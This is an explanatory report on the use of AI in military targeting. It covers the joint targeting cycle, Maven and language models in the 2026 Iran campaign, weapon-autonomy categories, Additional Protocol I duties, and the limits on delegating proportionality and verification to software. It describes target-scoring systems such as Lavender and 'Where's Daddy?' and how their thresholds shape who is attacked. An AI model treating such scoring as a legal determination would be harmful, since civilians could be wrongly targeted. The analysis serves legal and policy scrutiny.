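# AI in military targeting: assurance requirements and the legal limits on delegation

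## How targets are chosen and where AI enters

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, rank the possible targets and match a weapon or other response to each one. Several armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in that work. A decision-support system is software that gathers information, ranks candidates or recommends an attack, and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by anyone once an operator has activated it. An attacker has the same legal duties with either kind of system, but the moment at which a person can still carry them out differs. That moment depends on how the ordinary targeting process runs.

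### The law, the orders and the people

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war. Under its rule of distinction, an attacker may target only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, meaning the practicable steps to verify a target and reduce civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the position, in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, that this law covers every means of warfare, including AI, and that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

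Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when, where and against whom it may use force. They are often stricter than the law, and they cannot permit attacks that the law forbids. They usually set the standard of positive identification, which is how certain the force must be of a target's identity. They can also move a decision up the hierarchy. Under US doctrine in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a missile site may become a "sensitive" target if the estimated civilian harm exceeds the limit in the rules of engagement. The President or the Secretary of Defense then reviews the strike.

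Several people handle a target before anyone fires. An intelligence analyst works out what a place, object or person is. A targeting officer builds the case for attacking it and works out how, often with a munitions specialist called a weaponeer. A legal adviser (a staff judge advocate in US forces) advises on the law and the rules of engagement. The commander decides whether to attack, and the operator flies the aircraft or launches the weapon. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) relays an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* in which the lawyer comes in after the intelligence staff have built the target database and the weaponeer has matched munitions to it. In that sequence, a mistake about what a building is has already passed through both earlier steps by the time the lawyer is involved.

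### The six phases and the software in each

The Joint Chiefs divide targeting into a cycle of six phases, though staffs run some at the same time and return to earlier ones as things change. The main US example of AI in the cycle is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the software company Palantir.

Phase one is the commander's objectives, guidance and intent. The commander states what the operation is for, which targets come first, what identification they need, and who may validate them or approve the final list. Software has its smallest role here. The nearest reported use is simulating battle scenarios. Olson noted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) that *The Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude for this, as well as for intelligence assessments and target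 identification.

AI does most in phase two, target development and prioritisation. Analysts start from a whole system, such as an air defence network, and work down to its radar sites and airfields, and then to the runways or fuel stores whose loss would matter. They build an electronic folder on each target. Once staff have vetted and validated a target, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on striking it. A separate no-strike list covers protected places such as schools. Detection software searches satellite and drone imagery for objects or for changes since the last pass. Other software combines the results with radar signals, communications and existing databases, and ranks the output. None of this corrects outdated database records, and one such record appears to have led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

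People are harder to classify than radars. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, a phone enters an area under surveillance. Software translates a text message from the phone and raises an alarm at the words "launching soon". The analyst cannot read the dialect and the duty translator is away, so the translation goes unchecked. Telecoms records tie the phone to a 30-year-old man. A scoring model then rates him seven out of ten on his contacts, posts and movements, which meets the threshold for treating someone as a member of the opposing army. Airwars wrote the story as a warning, so it is not evidence of how often such errors happen, but it shows how every step after the translation depends on it.

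In phase three, capabilities analysis, the staff compare the available weapons with the most important parts of the target to work out the options. Maven matches munitions with targets in this phase. AI features that help spare civilians seem to be rarer. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that militaries rarely ask for such features and therefore do not get them.

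In phase four, the commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves a prioritised list of targets, and component headquarters assign aircraft, ships or missile units to it. Maven can identify the unit best placed to strike a given target and propose a course of action. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes reports that the Pentagon has used AI to evaluate whether a proposed attack is legal. If the reports are accurate, software now supplies part of the advice that a commander would expect from a lawyer.

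In phase five, mission planning and execution, units plan the route, timing and weapon settings, then carry out the attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven also proposes attack vectors and munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described commanders identifying a target and selecting a strike package by clicking on a screen.

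Combat assessment, phase six, determines whether the attack worked and whether to strike again. Klare reports that Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, so the end of one cycle starts the next. This speed is a problem if nobody looks at who was hurt. Lewis sees the biggest risk in failing to check the result afterwards, and considers this more important than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

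### Planned targets and targets against the clock

Deliberate targeting covers known targets that the force has planned to strike, either at a set time or on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours. Some of these are known targets that were not on the day's list. Others are unexpected, such as a missile launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel.

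The Joint Chiefs divide dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff detect a possible target, establish its identity and position, and keep it in view. In the "target" step they choose a weapon, check the restrictions and obtain approval. Then the unit attacks and the staff assess the result. The term "kill chain" usually refers to this sequence.

The same general standards of diligence apply to both planned and dynamic targeting. The Joint Chiefs accept that staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail, but they treat a target as fully developed only when there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. Having less time does not lower that threshold. Time pressure can come from targets that might escape, but a headquarters that uses AI to prepare planned strikes in bulk can put itself under the same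 pressure even when the targets are buildings.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to sort drone footage with computer vision. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected, and Palantir took over. The present system, Maven, combines radar signals, imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Stanley said it replaced "eight or nine systems" that commanders used to consult. According to Defense One, Maven generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses damage.

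The US air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds. By 11 March the total was 5,500 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At a conference covered in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), Stanley later put the total at 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Another official there said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September.

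These are counts of targets struck. Neither Harper nor Klare reports how many of those targets software nominated and how many had already been in US databases for years. The figures therefore give a fair idea of the tempo that Maven supported, but they are weak evidence of how much of the target selection it did.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, denies that AI picks the targets. In remarks that Stan reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026), Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. These figures imply that planning time per strike has fallen from at least four hours of human work (assuming eight-hour days and free weekends) to about 14 seconds. They come from a vendor and cover planning, so other people may still spend longer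 reviewing each target. But nobody can examine the evidence for a target in 14 seconds, so if Sankar is right about the pace, any real scrutiny has to happen at another stage of targeting.

Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven did. Klare writes that Palantir's system incorporated Claude in late 2024, and that commanders could use the combination to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. The Decoder, citing *The Washington Post*, describes a system that suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and priorities. Neither account separates Claude's contribution from the rest of Maven's. Defense One argues that Claude was an add-on. The parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage predate large language models, and according to Joshi, Claude helped to coordinate the other modules and did not itself recommend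 targets. That reading fits the software's history better, but the model could still do harm, because an interface that summarises the evidence can shape what its reader believes.

The model inside Maven has also changed. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted software for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago" and that its users now worked with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In October, Sankar said that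 Google's models and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron were also available, and that people who build applications on Maven choose among them. Sankar also said that the switch had no operational impact. Even so, test results from Maven running one model are weak evidence of how it performs with another.

### From decision support to autonomy

The US Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the target. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines the categories and uses "target selection" to mean identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The table also includes decision-support systems for comparison, although they are not among the directive's categories.

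| System | Who selects the target | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-support system | A person, with the software's output in view | Attacks with a separate weapon, after a person's decision |
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | An operator | Chooses the individual target or specific group; the weapon may then track it, time the shot and home in |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The weapon | Can step in and stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable |
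| Autonomous weapon system | The weapon | Nothing further is necessary after activation |

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons causes the most trouble, and it depends on the phrase "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not.

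Some homing missiles switch on their seekers only after launch. If an operator sees six tanks on a road and fires such a missile at them, it is semi-autonomous, provided that the unit's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that those six tanks are the only targets in the seeker's view when it switches on. If the operator instead orders the same missile to fly to a valley and hit any tank of that model, it is an autonomous weapon system, because the operator has chosen a class of object and a place, but the missile will select the tank. Adding a data link through which the operator can call off the attack makes it operator-supervised. The seeker and its software may be identical in all three cases. Even in the first case, the classification depends on a probability, because the six tanks may have driven off and others may have arrived, and the directive gives no figure for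 that probability.

The directive covers some functions that closely resemble Maven's. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that cue potential targets to operators or prioritise the targets operators have selected. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so the same functions appear to fall outside it when they run on a headquarters computer, and would not need the senior approvals it requires for many autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object to treating such software as a benign aid. Drawing on Israel's reported use of it since October 2023, they argue that it has become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets and can displace human judgement in legally significant decisions.

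Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it does not define "appropriate". Defense One reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets, but the directive contains no such rule.

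## Which decisions the law leaves with people

The main treaty on how to conduct an attack is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which adds to the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts. It does not mention software, but it imposes duties and in some cases names the people who must carry them out. How much of the work a commander can delegate to a machine depends on what each duty requires.

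### The rules on attack

Article 48 contains the basic rule of distinction, which binds the parties at all times, and Article 51 applies it to people. Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". This time limit matters for any system that scores people on past behaviour, because a farmer who carried ammunition to a firing position on Monday may be fully protected again on Thursday if he has not joined the armed group.

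Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon or method that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The article gives two further cases: bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one, and any attack that breaks the rule of proportionality. An enemy who hides among civilians breaks the law, but the attacker still has these duties.

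Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Vestner (2024) reports in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that commentators read "definite" as excluding purely political gains and merely potential ones. A bridge that carries supplies to the front can meet the test in March but fail it in April if the front has moved and only villagers cross it. A database entry listing it as a military bridge therefore establishes its legal status only as of the last check.

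Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) applies only to objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough to trigger these rules.

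Article 57 sets out what an attacker must do. Suppose that an intelligence file lists a warehouse as an ammunition store.

The first and widest duty is constant care, which applies to military operations in general, not only to attacks. *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), describes it as a duty of conduct that applies throughout planning and execution and becomes stricter as the risk to civilians rises. On this reading, it covers the staff who keep the warehouse file up to date months before anyone proposes a strike.

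Those who plan or decide on the attack must then do everything feasible to verify the target, including checking whether the ammunition is still there and whether part of the building is now a clinic. They must choose means and methods of attack that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, perhaps a smaller bomb or a strike at night when the workers have gone home. If they still expect harm to the families next door, they must apply the rule of proportionality and refrain from attacking when that harm would be excessive.

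Even after the decision, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the warehouse is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. The attacker must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets would give a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

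The treaty assigns verification, the choice of means and the proportionality decision to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which describes people, but it does not specify who must cancel an attack. A weapon that aborts when its camera detects a crowd can therefore help to fulfil the duty to cancel without taking over a decision that the treaty gives to a planner. If the weapon aborts wrongly, the attacker loses an opportunity, whereas a wrong decision to attack can kill someone.

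### States outside the Protocol

The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 parties as of June 2025. The United States and Iran signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel has not signed, so the Protocol as a treaty did not govern the US campaign against Iran and does not bind Israel in Gaza. Customary law binds these states instead. It consists of rules that arise from the general practice of states when they accept that practice as law.

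Most of the duties above are also customary law. Vestner treats distinction, proportionality and precautions as custom, and Diakonia's *Principle of precautions in attack* traces the duty to take precautions to Rule 15 of the Red Cross study of customary law. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty to verify likely to be custom in both civil and international wars. However, Vestner finds no clearly established customary rule on the presumption in case of doubt.

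The United States has changed its position on the presumption of civilian status. The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* is its official account of the law for US forces. The 2015 edition asserted that under custom "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", according to a commentary in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point. In another Lieber Institute commentary, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts quote the manual's earlier reasoning that fighters might exploit such a presumption by hiding among civilians, which would put civilians at greater risk.

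In July 2023 the department reversed this. Under the revised text, commanders must presume that persons and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. A commander must hold an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is lawful. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof, but it rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected advantage.

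Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Caroline Krass, the Department of Defense's general counsel, said in the department's announcement that the update made the law's requirements clearer. A critic in the Lieber Institute series objected that it imposed across the department a practice that the Army's own field manual had called "more restrictive" than the law. An article in Lawfare argued instead that the 2016 text had already nearly stated the presumption.

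Geoffrey Corn, a former Army intelligence officer who now teaches law, also doubted that practice would change much, but, writing for the Lieber Institute, he raised a harder problem. The strength of a presumption depends on how much evidence is needed to rebut it. Telling jurors that a defendant is innocent until proven guilty means little unless they know how much proof a conviction takes, and the manual requires only good faith. Corn finds the manual unclear on whether a commander has broken the law if he honestly believed a target was lawful but no reasonable commander would have.

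This gap matters more when software produces the candidates, because each name reaches the analyst already marked as a probable target. The easy course is then to look for reasons to remove a name, but the presumption requires the analyst to start from civilian status and look for reasons to depart from it. The manual leaves open whether a high score alone is reason enough, although Vestner expects armed forces to settle the question with a percentage.

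### The reasonable commander and the meaning of "feasible"

An attacker can make a mistake without breaking the law. The usual test is whether a reasonable military commander could have reached the same decision in good faith, on the information reasonably available at the time. Vestner calls this standard relatively subjective and notes that it leaves commanders a wide margin. The margin has limits, since the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol calls for common sense as well as good faith, and other commentators call for honesty and competence.

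AI affects this standard by changing what information is reasonably available. Wolf quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international criminal tribunal. In the committee's view, a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets and direct the forces to use "available technical means" to identify them. On that view, a commander who has a useful checking tool but doesn't use it would have to explain why.

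The duty is to do everything feasible, which States and commentators usually take to mean everything practicable or practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf weighs a precaution's humanitarian benefit, measured by the number of civilians it would spare, against its military disadvantages, which may include delay, extra staff, greater danger to the attacker's own troops, or a higher chance that the target escapes. On this view, a precaution is feasible, and therefore obligatory, if the benefit outweighs the disadvantages. Wolf adds that the two need not balance in the way the proportionality rule requires.

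In Wolf's example, a slower method of analysis would halve the number of people whom a system wrongly flags. If two in every ten flags are wrong, the slower method corrects ten in every hundred. If only one in a hundred is wrong, it corrects one in every two hundred. The same delay might be obligatory in the first case but not in the second. Even when a precaution is infeasible, an attack that omits it must still satisfy distinction and proportionality, and a method with an extremely high error rate may itself be indiscriminate if nobody corrects the errors.

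On this reading, a force that buys AI to save time can raise the legal standard it must meet. If software can compare every building on a target list with last week's satellite image overnight, the check takes so little effort that a commander can hardly call it infeasible. If the software is faster than human analysts but makes more mistakes, using the analysts is a possible precaution, and the commander must take it where feasible. Wolf sees no inherent reason why AI should be less accurate. If it is more accurate, the same argument favours using it.

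The difficult case is software that proposes targets faster than people can verify them. Lack of time is a legitimate consideration when a missile launcher is about to drive away. It is a weaker one when a building has been on a list for months and time is short because headquarters wants to strike hundreds of buildings in a day. Wolf's comparison lets the attacker count delayed strikes as a military disadvantage. But for many fixed targets, waiting a day loses little military advantage, and that loss has to outweigh the lives that another day of checking could save.

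### Who must make the legal determination

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the law requires individuals to determine whether an attack is lawful. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that machines may carry out certain technical tasks, but the duty to comply with the law rests with the humans using a system, not the system itself. The ICRC accepts that these tools can help a commander find out where civilians are, estimate incidental harm or choose a less destructive weapon, and suggests designing some specifically to recognise civilians and protective emblems. It says their outputs "can inform but must not displace" the legal determination. An earlier ICRC report on decision support applied this to automatic target recognition and to software that estimates collateral damage, stating that a technical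 indicator cannot substitute for a person's judgement that a target is lawful.

The US *Law of War Manual* starts from the same premise. According to the manual, the rules on attack impose obligations on persons and do not require a weapon to make legal determinations, even if its software can make factual ones, such as whether to select and engage a target. On the US view, the person who authorises the weapon's use must judge proportionality, so the weapon does not have to. This is a reply to critics who argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because no machine can understand proportionality.

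The two positions therefore agree about who answers to the law, but differ on how close the human judgement must be to the individual target. When an operator sends a missile into a valley to hit any tank of a given model, the US view allows the commander to judge before launch the valley, the tanks and the civilians likely to be there. The ICRC argues that even with a predictable weapon, a user who does not know the final target or the incidental harm will have difficulty applying rules that depend on context, so it wants strict new limits on such weapons.

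The US argument is sound, since a landmine or a torpedo does not make legal judgements either, but only if the person knew enough to judge. A commander who knows the valley is empty has made a real determination, but one who knows only that the software usually recognises tanks has not, because that commander does not know who lives there.

### Three stages at which a target can go wrong

Wolf divides the use of a decision-support system into three stages: legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. An error at any stage can make a civilian a target, so Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies to all three. Otherwise, careless work late in the process could undo careful work at the start. In Wolf's example, analysts carefully establish that a factory is a military objective, but the pilot, ordered to fly very high for safety, bombs a similar civilian factory instead.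 The 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was also an identification error, in which the attackers mistook the embassy for a different building.

**Legal qualification** determines which people or objects are lawful targets, either one by one ("this bridge") or as a class ("active members of armed group X"). Software may collect the facts, find earlier legal opinions and point out inconsistencies, but a person has to decide whether the law allows attacks on the class. An error here is the worst kind because later improvements in accuracy only help the force find more of the wrong people. Wolf found few concrete signs that states intended to use AI to support this stage. Reports that the Pentagon has used AI to evaluate the legality of proposed attacks suggest that the division between software's role and people's may already be shifting.

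The people who label training data can also make the legal decision without anyone noticing. Many systems learn from examples of known members of a group. If the examples include the group's tax officials and school inspectors along with its fighters, the model will also flag people who resemble tax officials. In practice, the labels have then changed the class of people being targeted, though no lawyer has approved attacks on those officials. The person responsible for legal qualification therefore needs to approve the labels as well as the written definition.

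**Classification** determines whether each person or object under examination belongs to the target class. Somebody must first choose a method and the features it will use. Some features are facts that make a person targetable, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. Others are proxies for those facts. A uniform, for example, is normally a very good proxy for membership of the enemy forces, which is what makes soldiers lawful targets. Where fighters wear no uniform, a force may combine many weak proxies instead.

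Wolf illustrates this with Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza, according to an April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine*. The report's factual basis is disputed. According to the magazine, Lavender rated most residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, using signs such as membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequent changes of phone and address. Anyone above a set threshold became a potential target.

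Software may calculate such a rating, but it cannot determine whether the proxies are good enough or where the threshold belongs. In Wolf's example, a person who shows every feature is a real member 99 times out of 100, but half of the real members do not show every feature. If the force lowers the threshold to 90 per cent of the features, it will find more fighters but also flag more civilians. Choosing between those outcomes is a legal judgement about precautions, and someone makes it well before an operator sees any name. The commander therefore has to take responsibility for the threshold and cannot treat it as a technical setting.

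A person must still decide whether the individual may be targeted. Lavender's users reportedly checked whether the target was male, because they knew of no female operatives. That check would catch a woman flagged by mistake but not a male civilian, since being male is not evidence of being a fighter. An operator who checks only the target's sex has not made the determination that the ICRC describes.

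Direct participation in hostilities is also hard to judge. Under the ICRC's guidance, which remains controversial, an act counts only if it meets a threshold of harm, causes that harm directly and has a "belligerent nexus", meaning a connection to the conflict. Vestner considers the first two observable but the third hard to establish, because it relates closely to the person's perceived intent. Software can report that a man is digging beside a road at night, but whether anyone may shoot him depends on whether he is planting a bomb or repairing a water pipe. Vestner expects armed forces that use algorithms to infer the answer from patterns of behaviour, much as the United States did in "signature strikes" on people whose identities it did not know. That prediction is plausible, but the practice would bypass the legal question, and expecting armed forces to adopt it does not make it lawful.

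**Identification and location** establish that the person at a given place is the one the force has classified. In ordinary combat, a soldier needs only to recognise either a member of the enemy force, when any member is a lawful target, or a particular individual who is the target. A system that classifies people from data and finds them later has to get both the classification and the identification right. If each is correct 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both will be correct about 81% of the time.

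Software may match a face or follow a phone, but a person must decide whether the match is good enough, since the target's brother may be carrying the phone. A person must also decide whether anything at the scene has changed the legal position. Article 41 protects anyone who is surrendering or has been left defenceless by wounds. Vestner reports trials in which software recognised signs of surrender such as raised hands or a white flag. Such software would be useful as an alarm, but its failure to detect a sign does not prove that the person can still fight.

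Where to attack is also a decision. According to *+972 Magazine*, a second system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted operators when a target reached home, and the target was then attacked there. Wolf notes that choosing this location would appear to maximise incidental harm, and treats the issue under the duty to choose means and methods that minimise such harm. Whoever sets the alert to trigger at the family home largely determines who else will be in the building, so a person needs to decide on that setting, just as a person needs to choose the bomb.

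### Weighing lives against military advantage

Proportionality is the hardest test to delegate, because even perfect information does not settle it. If software could predict exactly how many civilians a strike would kill and how it would affect the enemy's supplies, the commander would still have to decide whether the deaths were excessive. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, whom Vestner quotes, likens military advantage and civilian casualties to apples and oranges and calls comparing them "an art, not science". Comparing two unlike things requires a third to which both relate, as Noll (2013) points out in *Analogy at War*, and the Protocol does not provide one.

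Researchers have nevertheless modeled the comparison. Vestner describes a 2022 design by Tomasz Zurek and colleagues that gives numerical weights to the values counted as harm and as advantage, and also takes probabilities into account. Harm covers civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. Advantage includes ground gained, disruption of the enemy's activities and preservation of the attacker's own forces. In the model, harm is excessive if it outweighs the advantage.

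In a hypothetical case, a strike scores 60 points for military advantage in a model of this type and is expected to kill four civilians. If each death counts for 10 points, the harm is 40 and the strike may proceed, but at 20 points per death the harm is 80 and the strike is unlawful. Only the value placed on a life has changed, and no legal rule sets that value. Using the model therefore moves the legal judgement from the commander to whoever set the weights, possibly years earlier and without knowing anything about this strike.

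Vestner sees more promise in quantification than most lawyers do. The law is vague partly because states like the freedom that vagueness gives them. To use AI, they have to specify what they mean by doubt, feasibility and excessive harm, and those specifications may spread to decisions made without AI. Allies that share systems may adopt common standards, and the law could become more precise. This argument has some merit. Two commanders who weigh lives differently can both describe their decisions as reasonable, and an outsider has little basis for checking either claim. Explicit weights would at least make the disagreement visible.

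The critics reply that counting changes how people think. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) summarises the work of Taylor Woodcock, who concludes that these systems currently cannot make the contextual and qualitative judgements that proportionality requires. Another worry is anchoring, people's tendency to keep later judgements close to the first figure they see. An estimate of five deaths can make six seem acceptable, even when the right decision was to choose another hour and kill nobody. The casualty cut-off values that the Pentagon had dropped from its doctrine by 2018 carried a similar risk. They set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher approval, but busy staff could come to treat any figure below it as permission.

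Vestner's prediction of a more objective law is untested, because the evidence consists of existing tools and models, not records of how commanders decided with and without them. The critics have the better argument on the narrower point about delegation. Explicit weights might make decisions more consistent, but the decisions could be consistently wrong, and consistency does not establish what weight the law demands. The numbers are therefore best used to inform and challenge a commander's judgment. Software can estimate the harm, list the alternatives and warn a commander that a strike is out of line with previous ones. Somebody who knows the circumstances must then decide whether the harm is excessive and be able to explain why.

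### Three formulas for human control

States have tried to express the human role in a short phrase, and three such phrases recur. Vestner finds the states' definitions vague and diverse. Dozens of states submitted versions to the treaty talks on autonomous weapons in 2023, and the final report adopted none.

| Formula | Where it comes from | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
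| Meaningful human control | Campaigners and many states in the treaty talks | Nominal control, such as approving targets without the information or time to judge them | Whether a person must approve each target |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | US Directive 3000.09 | Weapon designs that prevent commanders and operators from exercising such judgement | What level is appropriate, and whether anyone must be able to intervene after activation |
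| Context-appropriate human involvement | The British defence ministry's 2022 policy *Ambitious, safe, responsible* | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement suited to the setting | Whether that involvement is live supervision or limits set in advance |

The three formulas can give different results for the missile in the valley. The US formula can allow it if the commander exercised proper judgement before launch, because its wording refers to judgement over the use of force, not control of the weapon in flight. The British formula can also allow it, because the policy treats setting a system's operating limits as a possible form of control, though the same limits might not suit a crowded city. Meaningful human control is the most demanding of the three on its stricter reading, which would forbid the missile because nobody chose the individual tank. On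 a looser reading, it would permit the missile if the operator could predict and limit its effects, which would make it similar to the other two.

"Control" has an advantage over "judgment" and "involvement" because it implies that the human decision determines what happens. A commander can exercise careful judgment about a weapon that then behaves unexpectedly, and a person can be involved in a process without being able to change its result. But "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", so states that agree to require "meaningful" control may still disagree about whether a particular weapon allows it.

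All three formulas grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, and they fit decision-support systems poorly. A person always makes the final decision with those systems, at least formally, so a state can claim to satisfy any of the formulas by pointing to the approval button. The ICRC's submission warns of a "human rubber stamp" who launches an attack solely on the system's output, without using all the information reasonably available to assess whether the attack is lawful. The duty to verify under Article 57 already forbids this where a fuller check is feasible, whichever formula the state prefers.

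## Turning the law and the rules of engagement into measurable requirements

The law sets no numerical standard for verifying a target, but a force that buys targeting software has to give its engineers and testers something to measure. Some rules are easy to turn into measurable requirements. For example, software can compare a set of coordinates with a list of hospitals. Rules such as proportionality cannot be converted this way, because no such comparison can establish whether ten deaths are excessive. Factual tasks, such as recognising a radar or matching a face, fall between these two cases, and testers can count how often a system gets them right.

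### Rules that software can check and rules that need judgement

| Rule or order | What software can check or supply | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| No-strike list | Whether the aim point is on or near a listed place | Whether the list is complete and correct |
| Permitted areas | Whether the target is inside the boundary | Whether civilians have moved into the area |
| Permitted times | The clock | Whether today is an exception, such as a market day |
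| Age of data | Hours since the last image or report | Whether anything has changed since then |
| Approval level | Whether the estimated number of civilian deaths exceeds a commander's limit | Whether the estimate is sound |
| Hostile intent | Speed, direction, a visible weapon | What the person means to do |
| Direct participation in hostilities | Location, contacts, observed acts | Whether the acts count as taking part, and whether they have ended |
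| Doubt | A score, and conflicts between sources | Whether the remaining doubt rules out an attack |
| Excessive harm | Estimates of harm for each option | Whether the harm is excessive |

The first five rows are mostly matters of fact, which software can check quickly and consistently. These checks work best as reasons to stop a strike. If the aim point is on a listed hospital, the software should block the strike until somebody has resolved the issue. The absence of a listing is only weak evidence that a site is not a medical facility, because a clinic that opened last month may not have been added yet.

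Armed forces already set some measurable requirements. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes NATO's target selection standards, which are set before any particular target is considered and specify how accurate and recent a detection must be. They cover the permitted error in location, the minimum size of an object, and whether it is moving. Denmark's military manual adds that the intelligence on a target should include several types of information, preferably independent ones. Software can count the sources, but independence is harder to establish because two reports may rely on the same intercepted phone call.

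A limit on the age of data has to vary with the target, because a single limit would be too strict for a runway, which stays in place, or too loose for a headquarters, which can move. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has deployed elsewhere.

The last four rows depend on context. Rules of engagement often permit force against someone who shows hostile intent, meaning signs of an imminent attack. A camera can measure how fast a car is approaching a checkpoint, but speed alone doesn't show whether the driver is a bomber or a parent with a sick child. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) reports that many states also recognise that it remains difficult to train an autonomous weapon system (AWS) to identify people who are surrendering, wounded or no longer taking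 part in hostilities. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) states that the definitions of "combatant" and "military objective" involve values as well as context and "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula".

How much can be measured also depends on the kind of target. An enemy air-defence radar is a military objective by nature. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, compares the radar signals it receives with a stored library of enemy air-defence signals, and dives on a match. It measures the feature that defines the target class. A house becomes a military objective only through its use, perhaps as a command post, and from the air it may look the same as the house next door. A low error rate on radars is therefore not evidence that a system can tell which houses are military objectives.

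### Positive identification

NATO doctrine, which Sari quotes, defines positive identification as recognising a specific object or person from observed characteristics, with reasonable certainty that it is a valid military objective. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog likewise defines it as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is legitimate. Forces identify targets by sight, by analysing electronic emissions, or with "identification friend or foe" equipment, which exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft and vehicles. This equipment can confirm that an aircraft or vehicle is friendly, but a missing reply does not prove that it is hostile, because civilian aircraft may not reply either.

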